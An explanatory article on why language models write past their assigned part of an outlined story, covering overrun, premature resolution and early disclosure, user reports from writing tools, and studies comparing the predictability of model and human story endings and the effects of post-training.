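# Why language models write past their assigned part of a story, and how this is measured and prevented

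## What does it mean for a language model to write past its part of a story?

People who want a long story from a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, usually plan it first. An outline divides the story into parts, with a short instruction for what should happen in each, and the model writes them one at a time. Users complain that the model sometimes continues past the end of a part. It writes events that belong to later chapters, reveals a secret too early, or settles a quarrel that the plan leaves unresolved.

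Take a story in four parts. Part 1 introduces Mara and her brother. The outline for the rest runs:

- Part 2: Mara finds a locked drawer, asks her brother about it, and he refuses to answer.
- Part 3: Mara opens the drawer by picking the lock.
- Part 4: Mara reads a letter showing that their father is alive.

The model gets the instruction for part 2. Its text starts well enough, with Mara finding the drawer and asking about it. But then her brother sighs and hands her the key, and she opens the drawer and reads the letter, which reveals that their father is alive. This leaves nothing to put in the two remaining parts of the outline.

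A brief is the instruction for one part of a story. Its scope is the set of events it allows, including the point where the part should end. An event is a development that changes a character, a relationship or the story world. The scope of part 2 contains three events and ends on the refusal.

A text overruns when it narrates events that the brief leaves out and the plan places later. Mara's story does this twice, when she opens the drawer (part 3) and when she reads the letter (part 4). Opening the drawer counts even though she uses a key instead of picking the lock. The brother giving her the key breaches the brief, which says that he refuses, but it isn't an overrun because no part of the outline mentions a key. It also spoils part 3, because the drawer is already open and she has no reason to pick the lock.

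Premature resolution means settling a conflict or question before the plan or the story's build-up calls for it. Part 2 should end with Mara's brother still refusing to talk. Once he gives in, that conflict is over, even if the drawer turns out to be empty. Early disclosure means revealing a fact to the reader or a character before the planned point. Here Mara and the reader both learn about the father two parts too soon.

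The three faults occur together here, but each can also occur alone. Suppose the brother refuses, as the brief says, and mutters that Dad doesn't want her in there. The drawer stays shut, but the present tense gives away the secret about the father. If he instead refuses and apologises, and Mara decides that she can live without knowing, the text adds no later event and reveals no secret, but it resolves the tension too early. If she picks the lock straight after the refusal and the text ends before she reads the letter, it overruns by one event but keeps the secret. *Spoiler Alert* (2026) reports premature resolution even in stories that models wrote without an outline.

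The closest published examples come from interactive fiction, where a player types actions and a model narrates the results. In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) turned 100 film synopses into games, each with an ordered list of plot steps and rules about which events must happen before others. One of their failure types, "Triggering Unknown Facts", is the same as early disclosure. In the *Toy Story* game, the narrator model wrote that nothing revealed "the presence of Buzz Lightyear" at a point when no toy had heard of him. The player learns from this denial that Buzz exists. In *Raiders of the Lost Ark*, Indiana Jones complained about snakes while he was still in the temple, long before the scene that should reveal his phobia. The paper also gives an invented example of overrun, in which the player, as Tony Stark in *Iron Man*, announces that he is flying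 away in his armour. The narrator lets him, although Stark has not yet built the armour or even been captured.

Ma and colleagues found breaches of the plot rules in 24% of games with GPT-5.2 and 54% with Kimi-K2.5, the lowest and highest rates among six models released between 2024 and 2026. This is only related evidence, because the rules cover more than timing and the player pushing the plot was another model instructed to cause trouble. With a cooperative player instead, the rate for GPT-4o-mini, the oldest of the six, fell from 26% to 9%.

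### What does not count as an overrun

Writing too many words is a separate fault from writing past the assigned part. Mara could search the room for two thousand words, ask her question and be refused, and the text would be far too long but still within scope. The failed version might be only three hundred words. Length is also hard to control. Wan and Chen (2026), in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking*, asked models for a 10,000-word story in a single response, and only 21% of first attempts by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 74% by GPT-5.6 Luna came within 20% of the target. Their system writes chapter by chapter, and a program counts the words in each draft and rejects any that miss the target range. This check would pass the bad version of part 2, which includes the father, if it had the right number of words.

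Harmless detail doesn't count either. The brief doesn't mention a coffee ring on top of the drawer or the brother's habit of rubbing his jaw, but a writer is free to add both. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) uses a distinction that scholars of narrative make between events, which are changes of state, and less significant occurrences. Ma and colleagues drew a similar line by keeping lasting facts in their record of each game and leaving out passing actions. The distinction isn't always clear. If Mara notices that the handle of a supposedly forgotten drawer has no dust on it, whether that is decoration or a clue depends on the rest of the story.

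A model can also leave out events it was assigned. Coverage is the share of a brief's events that the text narrates. The bad version of part 2 covers two of three, since the refusal never happens. A passage can therefore run past its part and still omit some of its brief, which is one reason a single score for "following the outline" is a poor measure of overrun. Omission also occurs without overrun. *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (2026) describes a model that had to write forty parts but wrote the first ten and then skipped to the fortieth. The ending came early there because 29 parts were missing, whereas in Mara's case it came early because part 2 narrated events from the parts after it.

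### How a model writes, and how it stops

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example "So long and thanks for", after which "all" might get a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To produce text, a program picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. This procedure is called next-token prediction.

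The end-of-sequence token marks the place where a text finishes. In training it comes after the last word of a document or a reply, so the model learns to predict it like any other token. Generation stops when the program draws this token or when the text reaches a length limit, often in the middle of a sentence. Stopping at the right place therefore depends on the model's predictions. After the brother's refusal, the model has to give the end-of-sequence token a high enough probability relative to all the sentences that could plausibly come next, and stories about locked drawers tend to continue at that point.

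The probabilities come from training, which has two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly web pages, with some books and other material. The resulting model can continue text, but Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, notes that it is not inherently good at following instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Jurafsky and Martin divide this phase into three stages: instruction tuning, where the model learns from examples of requests and responses; preference alignment, where it learns to favor responses that a person or another model preferred over alternatives; and reinforcement learning on problems with a clear right answer, such as mathematics. A brief is an instruction, so how well a model keeps to one depends heavily on post-training.

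A model's context window is the amount of text it can refer back to while it writes. Anthropic's *Glossary* likens it to working memory. It used to be a tight constraint on fiction, but by 2026, according to Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, the company's flagship models could hold up to a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. When a conversation nears the limit, the application replaces the earlier text with a summary written by the model, which may lose details. Even a long novel's outline takes up a tiny fraction of such a window, so no technical limit prevents a program from showing the model the whole plan every time.

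### Writing part by part from an outline

Some recent systems show the model the whole plan. In Wan and Chen's system, a model first writes a premise and a chapter outline, with a title, a description and a target word count for each chapter. A 10,000-word story gets ten chapters and a 100,000-word story gets forty. The outline then stays fixed. The prompt for each chapter contains the user's original request, the full outline, a story state, and the title and description of the chapter to write now. The description is the brief. The story state explicitly lists what has happened, what is true now and what remains unresolved. It replaces the text of the earlier chapters in the prompt, though the model can look them up if it needs the exact words.

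If a system like this writes Mara's story, the prompt for part 2 includes the lock-picking and the living father, although the brief for that part mentions neither. Including later events can help the model plant the right clues and avoid ruling out a later scene. But Yang, Klein and colleagues (2022) warned in *DOC*, which describes a system for stories of about 3,500 words, that future plot points in the prompt risk "premature generation of future events". They had seen this happen when they tried to add such material to Re³, an earlier system that used GPT-3. They still put the next outline item into DOC's prompts, because it helped one passage lead into another, and used a second, smaller model to steer the text towards the current item. Their observation shows that the problem existed by 2022, but models have changed too much since then for it to indicate how large the problem is now.

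In some planning methods, the secrets are written down before any scenes exist. *Fabula* (2026), a storytelling assistant, first prompts a model for the uncertainties a story must resolve, such as "What is the secret weapon?", and for concrete answers to them. It then plans the scenes in detail. This is a sensible way to plot, but it means the answer to every mystery exists in plain words from the start, so whoever builds the system has to decide which prompts will include it.

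Commercial tools split stories more finely. Many use beats, small outline units that usually cover one or a few events within a scene. In *Setting the Scene for Better Prose* (2025), Sudowrite, which sells writing software to novelists, announced that it was replacing beats with scenes in its chapter generator, partly so that the prose would follow directions more closely. The writer lists the scenes and the software drafts the chapter. There is no length setting, but more scenes make a longer chapter, so the list determines both what happens and roughly how long the chapter will be.

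### What users report

One Sudowrite customer, who writes mostly with Claude, uses the term "scope creep" for when the model keeps elaborating beyond the scene's instructions. The user had seen this with both beats and scenes, and suspected that it gets worse when two scenes share a location, because writers usually start a new scene when the location changes. The model may then "jump ahead" and write parts of the second scene into the first. The user said that merging the two scenes doesn't work well, because the model then condenses the material and drops details, and asked for a switch that enforces "scene separation".

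Another Sudowrite user complains of premature resolution in an undated post, *No Resolution Needed*. The user writes that the tool often tries to resolve the conflict, as an author would when ending a chapter. The user wanted to expand short snippets into longer prose, so these endings got in the way.

In AI Dungeon, a text game in which a model narrates the player's adventure, the model sometimes ends the story on its own. Latitude, the game's maker, describes the problem in a help page titled *The AI says the story is over*. The model may write "THE END", kill the player's character without warning, announce the end of the chapter, thank the player for reading, or ask for support on Patreon. Latitude explains that the model guesses the next likely word from things it has read on the internet, where stories do end with thank-you notes and requests for reviews. It advises players to retry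 and, if that fails, to go back and change a few words. The page has a 2024 copyright notice and may describe older models. Because the game has no outline, these cases are related to premature resolution but are not overruns.

A player of a different story game, Manambina, ran into something closer to an overrun. In the middle of a mission, the player's character only suggested going back for repairs, but the next message was already set in the repair area. The player had expected the partner to object, or at least to answer, and said the previous model had handled such moments perfectly.

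Posts like these show that the failure happens, but not how often, because people who get the scene they asked for have little reason to post, and few of the posts identify the model version. Models can also linger too long in a scene. AI Dungeon's *AI Models and their Differences* recommends that players using the model Muse add "Keep scenes moving" to their notes to prevent this, and advertises another model, Hearthfire, with the promise that it "won't rush you toward the next plot point". Pace evidently varies between models, and players disagree about which pace is right.

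### When running on is welcome

A continuation is an overrun only if the writer has planned where the part should stop. A writer with no fixed idea of what comes next may be glad to see the drawer open, and can keep or cut the letter. Novelcrafter's *What is the difference between "scene beat" and "continue writing"?* explains that the "continue writing" command is for writers who want the model to go on without further guidance. Scene beats can also be left loose on purpose. A Novelcrafter lesson based on *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz* recommends a simple summary when the writer wants to give the model the most creative freedom, and a detailed one when the writer already knows how the scene should go. In the simple version, Uncle Henry spots a cyclone and orders everyone in. If a model given that summary carries Dorothy's house into the sky, it may have done what the writer hoped. The Sudowrite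 user who complained of scope creep also admitted that the extra material was sometimes good for inspiration. The same paragraph about the letter can be welcome in a first draft and a fault in part 2 of a finished outline, so a model can't distinguish the two cases unless the brief makes the stopping point clear.

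## How early do models resolve a plot, compared with human writers?

A model that writes a whole story without an outline has no assigned part to overrun, but it can still resolve the conflict too soon. To judge what counts as too soon, researchers have mostly compared models' stories with those of human writers. These comparisons give evidence about premature resolution or related traits, such as predictable endings, but only indirect evidence about models that have a brief to follow.

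### Turning points in film plots

*Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (Tian, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes plots by five turning points. The opportunity starts the story, and the change of plans sets the main goal. At the point of no return, the main character commits to that goal. Everything goes wrong in the major setback, and the climax resolves the main story. In Mara's story, finding the drawer is the opportunity and reading the letter is the climax.

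Researchers compared where turning points fell in stories by human writers and by GPT-4, using 440 film synopses marked by sixteen annotators, three to each synopsis. The first three turning points fell in about the same places, but GPT-4 put the major setback and the climax earlier than human writers did and often spent less text on them. The human stories also scored higher on arousal, a measure of emotional intensity that the researchers used as a sign of suspense, and the gap grew from the midpoint on.

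This is a direct comparison of timing, but it covers only one model, the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The team tested other models only on how well they understood stories. The paper plots the positions of the climaxes without giving averages, so it's hard to say how much earlier GPT-4's came. A climax can also come early either because the writer hurries through the middle or because the writer reaches the climax at the usual pace and then takes a long time to wrap up.

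### Guessing the ending a hundred times

*Spoiler Alert* covers newer models with a different method. Its 100-Endings metric measures how well a language model can guess the end of a story from an unfinished text:

1. A program splits the story into sentences and chooses cut points between 10% and 99% of the way through, skipping any that come right after a very short sentence.
2. At each cut point, a model called Qwen3-32B gets the text so far and describes in two or three sentences how the story will end. It does this 100 times independently, at a high temperature, a setting that gives unlikely words a better chance and so makes the guesses more varied.
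3. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, acts as the judge. It compares each guess with the real remainder of the story and answers yes or no.
4. The program works out the share of guesses that fail to match, which the paper calls the no-rate.

The formula is:

no-rate(*i*) = 1 − (*y*₁ + *y*₂ + … + *y*₁₀₀) / 100

Here *i* is the cut point, and each *y* is 1 if the judge accepts that guess and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose the text breaks off when Mara's brother refuses to talk. If 85 of 100 guesses are wrong (she finds money, a gun or a stranger's diary) and 15 are right (she learns that her father is alive), the no-rate is 0.85. If the brother has already muttered that Dad doesn't want her in there, far more of the guesses will be right.

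A story's mean no-rate is the average over all its cut points, and its late no-rate is the average over those where the reader has at least 80% of the text. A third measure is the lowest no-rate in the ten cut points after each peak, as a percentage of that peak. For example, if the no-rate falls from a peak of 0.8 to a low of 0.4, the measure is 50%.

The researchers scored short stories of up to 5,000 words. The *New Yorker* stories date from 1945 to 2019. The model stories came from the top ten models on EQ-Bench, a creative writing leaderboard where each model answers 32 prompts in a single attempt.

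| Stories | Number | Mean no-rate | Late no-rate | Kept after a peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* | 261 | 0.765 | 0.607 | 52% |
| Tell Me a Story (writing workshops) | 100 | 0.693 | 0.311 | 39% |
| StoryStar (public website) | 100 | 0.656 | 0.375 | 35% |
| Top ten models | 320 | 0.630 | 0.215 | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 32 | 0.694 | 0.329 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 32 | 0.611 | 0.185 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32 | 0.606 | 0.137 | 15% |

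In the last fifth of a *New Yorker* story, about six in ten guesses are still wrong, compared with about two in ten for the models' stories. The two amateur collections fall in between but much closer to the models, so the gap between the magazine and the amateurs is more than half as large as the gap between the magazine and the models.

GPT-5.2 did about as well as the workshop writers on all three measures, while the two Claude models did much worse. The paper's conclusion that language models "cannot hold tension" is therefore too sweeping for GPT-5.2. All three models date from the winter of 2025–26 and wrote without a plan. Their late scores rose when they were given a detailed plan first.

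### Do human readers agree with the metric?

Five humanities scholars read six stories and rated from 1 to 5 how well each one kept up its tension. Their average ratings tended to rise with the no-rate (a rank correlation of 0.66), but six stories are too few to rule out chance (p = 0.156). In all five of the pairs with the widest gaps in no-rate, the scholars rated the story with the higher no-rate as tenser. But the average ratings were close even in the pair with the widest gap, at 2.6 for the story with the highest no-rate (0.865) and 2.4 for the story with the lowest (0.449).

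Three of the scholars also judged 600 guesses, with two people marking whether each predicted event really happened. The two people agreed 70.5% of the time, and when they did, the judge model gave the same answer in 68.3% of cases. The judge was weakest in roughly the last third of a story, even though the people agreed with each other more there than elsewhere. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the people scored 0.495 there and the judge scored 0.271 against them. The late no-rate, where models look worst, therefore depends on the judge's least reliable verdicts.

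The judge's instructions are also looser than the paper's description of them. The main text of *Spoiler Alert* describes a strict standard that a vague similarity of theme doesn't meet. But under the prompt in the appendix, the judge should accept a guess if it has similar characters, similar types of events or "a matching emotional arc". A low no-rate can therefore mean that Qwen3 guessed the mood of the ending but got the events wrong.

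All six stories in the human check came from models. The check therefore gives some support for using the metric to compare one model's story with another's, but it can't confirm the gap between models' stories and those in the *New Yorker*.

### Are the models' stories just shorter?

The *New Yorker* stories average 3,365 words and the models' stories 1,367. A longer story could be harder to predict because it has more plot. In a regression that separated the effect of length from that of the source, the models' mean no-rate was still about 0.10 lower than the magazine's. Length had a small effect.

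The paper also compares late no-rates among stories of similar length. Between 1,070 and 1,789 words, *New Yorker* stories score 0.325 and the models' stories 0.222, a gap about a quarter the size of the overall one (0.607 against 0.215). The gap widens to 0.551 against 0.295 for stories of up to 3,125 words. It is wider still above that, but only five of the models' stories are that long, compared with 160 from the *New Yorker*. The models therefore resolve more predictably than the magazine's writers at every length, but the overall figures mostly compare long stories with short ones. The paper states that the models come last in every band, but amateur stories from StoryStar score lower, at 0.202, in the band from 1,070 to 1,789 words.

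Genre matters less, explaining 2.8% of the variation in mean no-rate among the *New Yorker* stories. Romance was the one genre the researchers could match reasonably well across the two groups. The magazine's 24 love stories averaged 0.746, and the models' 40 romances averaged 0.564. For horror the averages were 0.680 and 0.665, but the magazine had only five such stories.

### Linear plots and loose ends

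A predictable ending might come from a simple plot. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared plots on a much larger scale. A model turned each of 10,272 published short stories into a writing prompt of at most 120 words. Five other models then each wrote a story from every prompt: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. With the human originals, this made 61,608 stories, averaging 4,753 words. Gemini 3 Flash then answered 304 multiple-choice questions about each story, such as how often it jumps in time.

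| Feature | Human | Models |
|---|---|---|
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Protagonist's own choice brings about the resolution | 46% | 69% |
| Resolution through inner understanding or acceptance | 27% | 47% |
| Unbroken chain of cause and effect (1–5) | 3.92 | 4.20 |
| Jumps in time (1–5) | 2.40 | 2.12 |
| Time jumps used to delay a revelation (1–5) | 1.96 | 1.68 |

The models' plots tend to follow a single line from beginning to end. Human writers more often jump around in time, and they use the jumps to hold back information. Saving revelations for late in the story was one of the traits that best distinguished human writers from all five models. Russell and colleagues add that models leave fewer loose ends and that people are more comfortable with ambiguous endings, but give no separate figures for either claim.

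The figure for inner acceptance is the most relevant to premature resolution. Nearly half of the models' stories end their main conflict this way, as Mara's would if she made her peace with the locked drawer. However, the study doesn't record when in the story this happens, so some of these resolutions may come on the last page, where they wouldn't be premature.

One result suggests that the models were less hasty than people: they spent slightly more effort on building up the characters before putting them in serious danger (2.99 against 2.76 on a five-point scale). Gemini wrote the tidiest endings and drew them out, and a longer ending alone would place the climax earlier as a share of the text. Claude favored epilogues. GPT-5.4 was more inclined to leave a reconciliation partial or ambiguous, and DeepSeek put crucial background near the start, while the other models held it back.

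These comparisons are biased because the human authors never saw the prompts, which a model wrote by summarizing their finished stories. A 120-word summary has little room for subplots, so a model that follows it will probably write fewer of them. The summary may also reveal what the author kept hidden. The sample prompt in the paper, for a story about burned human remains, mentions the medical link that the investigator uncovers and names the doctor involved. A fairer test would give the same prompts to people, but, as *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026) points out, the dataset has no such stories.

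Three of the five models also wrote about half as much as the human authors, although the prompts specified a length. Russell and colleagues showed that a classifier using all the plot features could tell human stories from models' stories just as well when the lengths matched. They didn't repeat this check for individual features such as subplots.

Two annotators checked 240 of Gemini's answers and mostly agreed with them. The later study recoded 14 features for 40 of the prompts and found that the models' stories still resembled each other, but less than the original values suggested. The direction of the findings is probably right, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

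### Why a predictable ending isn't an early event

A story's predictability doesn't always show whether its events happen too early. If Mara reads the letter in part 2, the story has overrun, but it may now be harder to guess because readers don't know where her father has been or who else knew. The no-rate could then go up. A story can also keep every event in its place and still be easy to predict. "The Fellow", a *New Yorker* story by Joy Williams, has a mean no-rate of 0.403, far below the models' average, because so little happens in it. A guest at a writers' residency vanishes in a flood and a dog starts to talk, but after each of these small surprises the ending briefly becomes guessable again.

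The clearest example of early closure in *Spoiler Alert* is a romance by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The prompt asked for a story with an ambiguous ending about a famous actor who hides from photographers in a Welsh bookshop. The owner is rude to him at first, but about 64% of the way through she invites him into the back room for tea, and the no-rate drops to 0.29 and stays low. *Spoiler Alert* contrasts this with John Updike's "Snowing in Greenwich Village", in which a husband walks an attractive guest home while his wife is ill. The reader wonders until the last lines whether he will start an affair, and he doesn't. With 91% of the text revealed, 45 of the 100 guesses are still wrong.

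The researchers say that Claude's story confirms the attraction and so closes off the plot. It certainly warms up early. But nobody in it kisses or declares anything, and it ends with the two of them still drinking tea: "Neither of them suggested he leave sooner than that." What the reader can foresee is the mood. If this had been a scene in a longer outline, with the first kiss planned for the next one, it would have stayed within its scope. (It would have failed on coverage, because the prompt also asked for a moment when the actor notices that he is bleeding, and Claude left that out.)

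It is also uncertain whether human readers would find the models' endings so easy to guess. Qwen3 is a language model too, and it may predict other models' writing better than people's. The researchers kept Qwen3 out of the story writing, so it never had to guess the endings of its own stories, but its writing could still resemble that of the models they used. Russell and colleagues found that the five models in their study wrote plots more like one another's than like people's. There may also be a bias in the other direction. If Qwen3 had seen some of the *New Yorker* stories in training, their endings would have been easier for it to guess, and the true gap would be larger than the measured one.

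The choice of magazine also matters, because the *New Yorker* selects for ambiguity and its stories go through months of revision. Sui (2026), in *LLMs Exhibit Significantly Lower Uncertainty in Creative Writing Than Professional Writers*, had 28 models continue human stories sentence by sentence, and used each model's own probabilities to measure how surprising its sentences were compared with the author's. The human sentences were typically two to four times as surprising. The gap was wider for post-trained models, and clearly wider for the *New Yorker* than for Tell Me a Story. Sui counts the Tell Me a Story workshop writers as professionals, although *Spoiler Alert*, which Sui co-wrote, labels the same collection amateur. Surprise in the next sentence is also different from uncertainty about the ending, and a writer of cosy mysteries may want less of each than *New Yorker* stories have.

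*Steering Readerly Dynamics* (Li, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) used less highbrow fiction, including older books from Project Gutenberg and a collection of moral tales, and a newer model, GPT-5.5. A model read each story piece by piece and scored the suspense from 0 to 100. When two scores differed by more than 20 points, the scoring model mostly agreed with human readers about which continuation was closer to the original, but differences below 10 meant little. GPT-5.5's suspense curves differed from those of the human stories, and came closer when a smaller model trained on human stories set its next suspense target. The main results report only the distance between the curves, so they don't show whether GPT-5.5 lets the suspense drop too early or too late.

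The parallel experiment with stand-up comedy shows the difference in timing more clearly. A comedian complaining about school mathematics spends one passage on setup and delivers the punchline in the next, while Qwen3.5-27B, continuing from the same opening, delivers a punchline in both passages.

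## Does training make models hurry towards a resolution?

Three explanations might account for plots that resolve early, and each predicts something different:

- Pretraining text contains many short stories that wrap up within a few hundred words. If models learned their pace from these, a base model, which has only been through pretraining, should resolve plots about as early as the finished assistant.
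- Post-training rewards answers that are complete, clear and helpful, and an open ending can look like an unfinished answer. If this is the cause, a base model should resolve plots later than the assistant built from it.
- Human raters and LLM judges may prefer familiar, resolved stories. If so, they should choose the resolved version when two stories differ only in the ending, and models should change most at the stage where they learn from preferences.

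The explanations overlap because raters' preferences are part of what post-training rewards. The evidence for them is indirect. The studies below measured related traits, such as predictable wording or muted emotion, but none counted overruns or recorded when a plot resolved.

### One set of stories, four stages of training

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, followed a single model through its training. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its OLMo models at each stage of training, and the researchers compared the 32B base model with the versions released after each of three post-training stages. These stages were supervised fine-tuning (SFT, another name for instruction tuning), direct preference optimization (DPO, a method of preference alignment) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

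Each version continued the same human-written stories: 3,023 from the *New Yorker*, 230 from Tell Me a Story and 100 from StoryStar. The stories broke off 40%, 60%, 80% or 90% of the way through, and each version wrote five continuations from each point. The researchers compared the continuations with the original text on theme, emotion and style.

For theme, a program turned every sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and measured the distance between each sentence and the next. The score is:

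variation in topic shifts = standard deviation of the distances / mean distance

A passage that stays with Mara's drawer for five sentences and then jumps to a funeral ten years earlier scores high. One that moves on by the same amount with every sentence scores low. For emotion, a classifier gave each sentence a label such as curiosity, anger or neutral. For style, the researchers measured how much the writing varied from story to story. These are the results for the *New Yorker* stories:

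| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in topic shifts | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Difference from human | – | −8% | −15% | −22% | −22% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 26% | 14% | 13% |
| Sentences showing conflict | 20% | 47% | 11% | 8% | 8% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 35% | 43% | 45% |
| Variation in style (human = 1) | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

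The base model overdid surprise and conflict, and the last two versions used much less of both than the human authors did. In one of the paper's examples, a painter wakes up after a painted room seemed to cross into real life. The base model writes, "Something was terribly wrong," while the final version writes, "He sat up slowly, joints creaking, but felt strangely refreshed."

None of the three measures shows when a plot resolves, although the results sound like a story winding down. Mara could read her father's letter in a furious passage full of sudden jumps, or still be standing in front of the locked drawer in calm, even prose. The study therefore supports the post-training explanation only indirectly.

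Another problem is that the base model saw only the story so far, while the other versions also got an instruction to continue it "to its conclusion" in about as many words as the author had used. Even if the researchers had marked where each conflict ended, they couldn't have told whether the tuned models resolved the conflicts because of their training or because of the instruction.

Li and colleagues checked how much the instruction affected their measures by giving it to the base model as plain text. On the *New Yorker* stories, the base model's variation in topic shifts rose from 0.093 to 0.100, almost the human level for that comparison (0.101), while the DPO and RLVR versions scored 0.079. On the two amateur collections, the base model with the instruction matched the human writers or slightly exceeded them. The model therefore showed hardly any flattening of theme after pretraining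 alone. The result for style is less clear, because the instruction alone cut the base model's variation on the *New Yorker* stories from 3.02 times the human level to 0.70 times. Preference training then reduced it to 0.34 times.

The results also change near the end of a story, which the averages don't show. From the 40% point, the base model's topic shifts varied about as much as the human authors' (0.106 against 0.107), while the DPO version's varied much less (0.082). From the 90% point, the base model scored 0.075, slightly below the 0.078 of all three later versions and far below the human 0.100. Post-training therefore did not make topic shifts more even in the last tenth of a story, where a hurried ending would show. The base model's scores are less reliable, though, because its continuations were often only a few sentences long.

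The team also compared base and tuned versions of three older models, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B. Topic shifts became more even in all three, though Gemma barely changed on the *New Yorker* stories. The share of sentences showing surprise, curiosity or conflict fell in every comparison, but it ended within about two points of the human level on the *New Yorker* stories and stayed above it on the other collections. With OLMo, it had fallen far below the human level. OLMo's very muted emotion may therefore come from its particular training.

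Li and colleagues suggest three possible causes of the flattening. Annotators may reward conventional continuations, the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning may contain too much businesslike prose, or rewards for checkable answers may favor common story structures. They couldn't change one part of the training at a time to test these ideas, so they don't identify which data or rewards are responsible.

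Sui suggests that another cause may be training models to avoid uncertain statements. Developers do this so that models make up fewer facts, but fiction depends on some uncertainty.

### Which stage changes the writing?

In OLMo, only some of the change came at the DPO stage, where most of it should appear if raters' preferences were the main cause. Conflict fell mostly during supervised fine-tuning, surprise and curiosity fell mostly during DPO, and the two stages flattened the topic shifts about equally.

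*Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) found a change even earlier in training in two small model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr. Each version wrote very short stories from ten prompts, and the study used the other family's base model to measure how surprising the wording was. After supervised fine-tuning, the wording was 9% less surprising in OLMo-2's stories and 25% less surprising in Zephyr's. Preference training didn't reduce the surprise any further.

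Other work attributes the problem to the preference stage. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved the variety of a model's answers and DPO reduced it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning can increase or reduce variety, depending on the model and the data. These results don't necessarily conflict, since a model can use more predictable words and still give varied answers.

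A small amount of post-training data may also have a large effect. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4-Mini, using prompts no more specific than "Write a story." Of these stories, 88% contained at least one of eleven stock words, such as "lighthouse", "Elias" or "Mara". "Elias" appeared 2,428 times per million words, compared with 2.7 in contemporary novels.

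One of the four models was a small OLMo model, whose training data is public, so the researchers could look for the source of the stock words. The words were rare in the pretraining text, which counts against the idea that models simply repeat whatever was most common there. They appeared in 3% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8% of those used for DPO and 11% of those used for reinforcement learning. But even these stories used the words far less often than the models did, and Hamilton and Mimno can't fully explain the difference. They studied names, jobs and settings, so their findings may not apply to endings.

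### Do raters prefer resolved stories?

There is good evidence that raters like familiar text. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* explains, Zhang and colleagues showed in 2025 that annotators tend to choose the answer to which a base model assigns a higher probability, even when both answers are equally correct. Researchers call this typicality bias. A model trained on such choices will learn the bias even if the training works perfectly.

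Readers often like models' stories too. In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), 67% of preference ratings favored the model's story as more enjoyable than a human one. But this depends on the reader. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) sorted readers into two groups by which features of a text best predicted their ratings, and most literary critics fell into one group and most lay readers into the other. If developers hire mostly lay readers as raters, their models will learn lay readers' tastes.

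LLM judges can favor models' stories more strongly than people do. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human raters found stories by people and by models largely indistinguishable in quality, but the LLM judge clearly favored the models' stories.

The EQ-Bench leaderboard has a similar bias. Its judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave 82 to 84 points out of 100 to stories by GPT-5.2 and two Claude models, and 79 to *New Yorker* stories. None of the leaderboard's 22 criteria directly measures tension, and *Spoiler Alert* suggests that the scoring rewards structural completeness instead. Predictability alone can't explain the scores, because the judge gave the two amateur collections only 61 and 46 points, although their endings were easier to guess than the magazine's. The criteria also include following instructions, and the magazine's authors had no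 prompt to follow.

One verdict printed in *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) does mention closure. An LLM judge compared two nearly identical stories about a bee called Buzzy. In one, Buzzy and the other bees become known as the best bee team in the forest, and in the other they have a fun day playing together. The judge chose the first, partly for its "stronger conclusion". This is a single example, and both stories end happily with nothing left to resolve.

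Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether post-training makes models prefer predictable stories when they judge them. They took the same small models that had written more predictably after training and had them choose the better of two stories. No trained model chose the more predictable story even one percentage point more often than its base model did. But with only ten prompts, the researchers couldn't rule out a shift of about five points on the pairs that differed most. When asked which story was more creative, one trained model chose a story with its words scrambled over the original 87% of the time.

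These experiments make it plausible that raters push models towards conventional stories. They don't show that raters want the conflict resolved sooner, because none of them gave raters two versions of a story that differed only in whether the conflict was resolved.

### The case for pretraining

In *The Storyteller in the Model*, Rigby, Saremi and colleagues (2026) argue that models inherit story patterns, including tension and resolution, from the human text they learn from. They also see these patterns outside fiction, since people describe their own lives in terms of conflict, outcome and change, and bloggers and journalists try to hold readers' attention in similar ways. Their review of earlier studies mainly covers long conversations, where they think a model may drift away from what the user wants and towards a dramatic turn or a neat ending.

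They raise several objections to their own argument:

- Training on human feedback changes a model so much that it is hard to trace a habit back to the original text.
- Much of that text is technical or explanatory and doesn't follow a story pattern.
- In one experiment, people could often tell a model's moral arguments from human ones, perhaps because the model's were more polished. A model that had simply absorbed human writing should have sounded more human.

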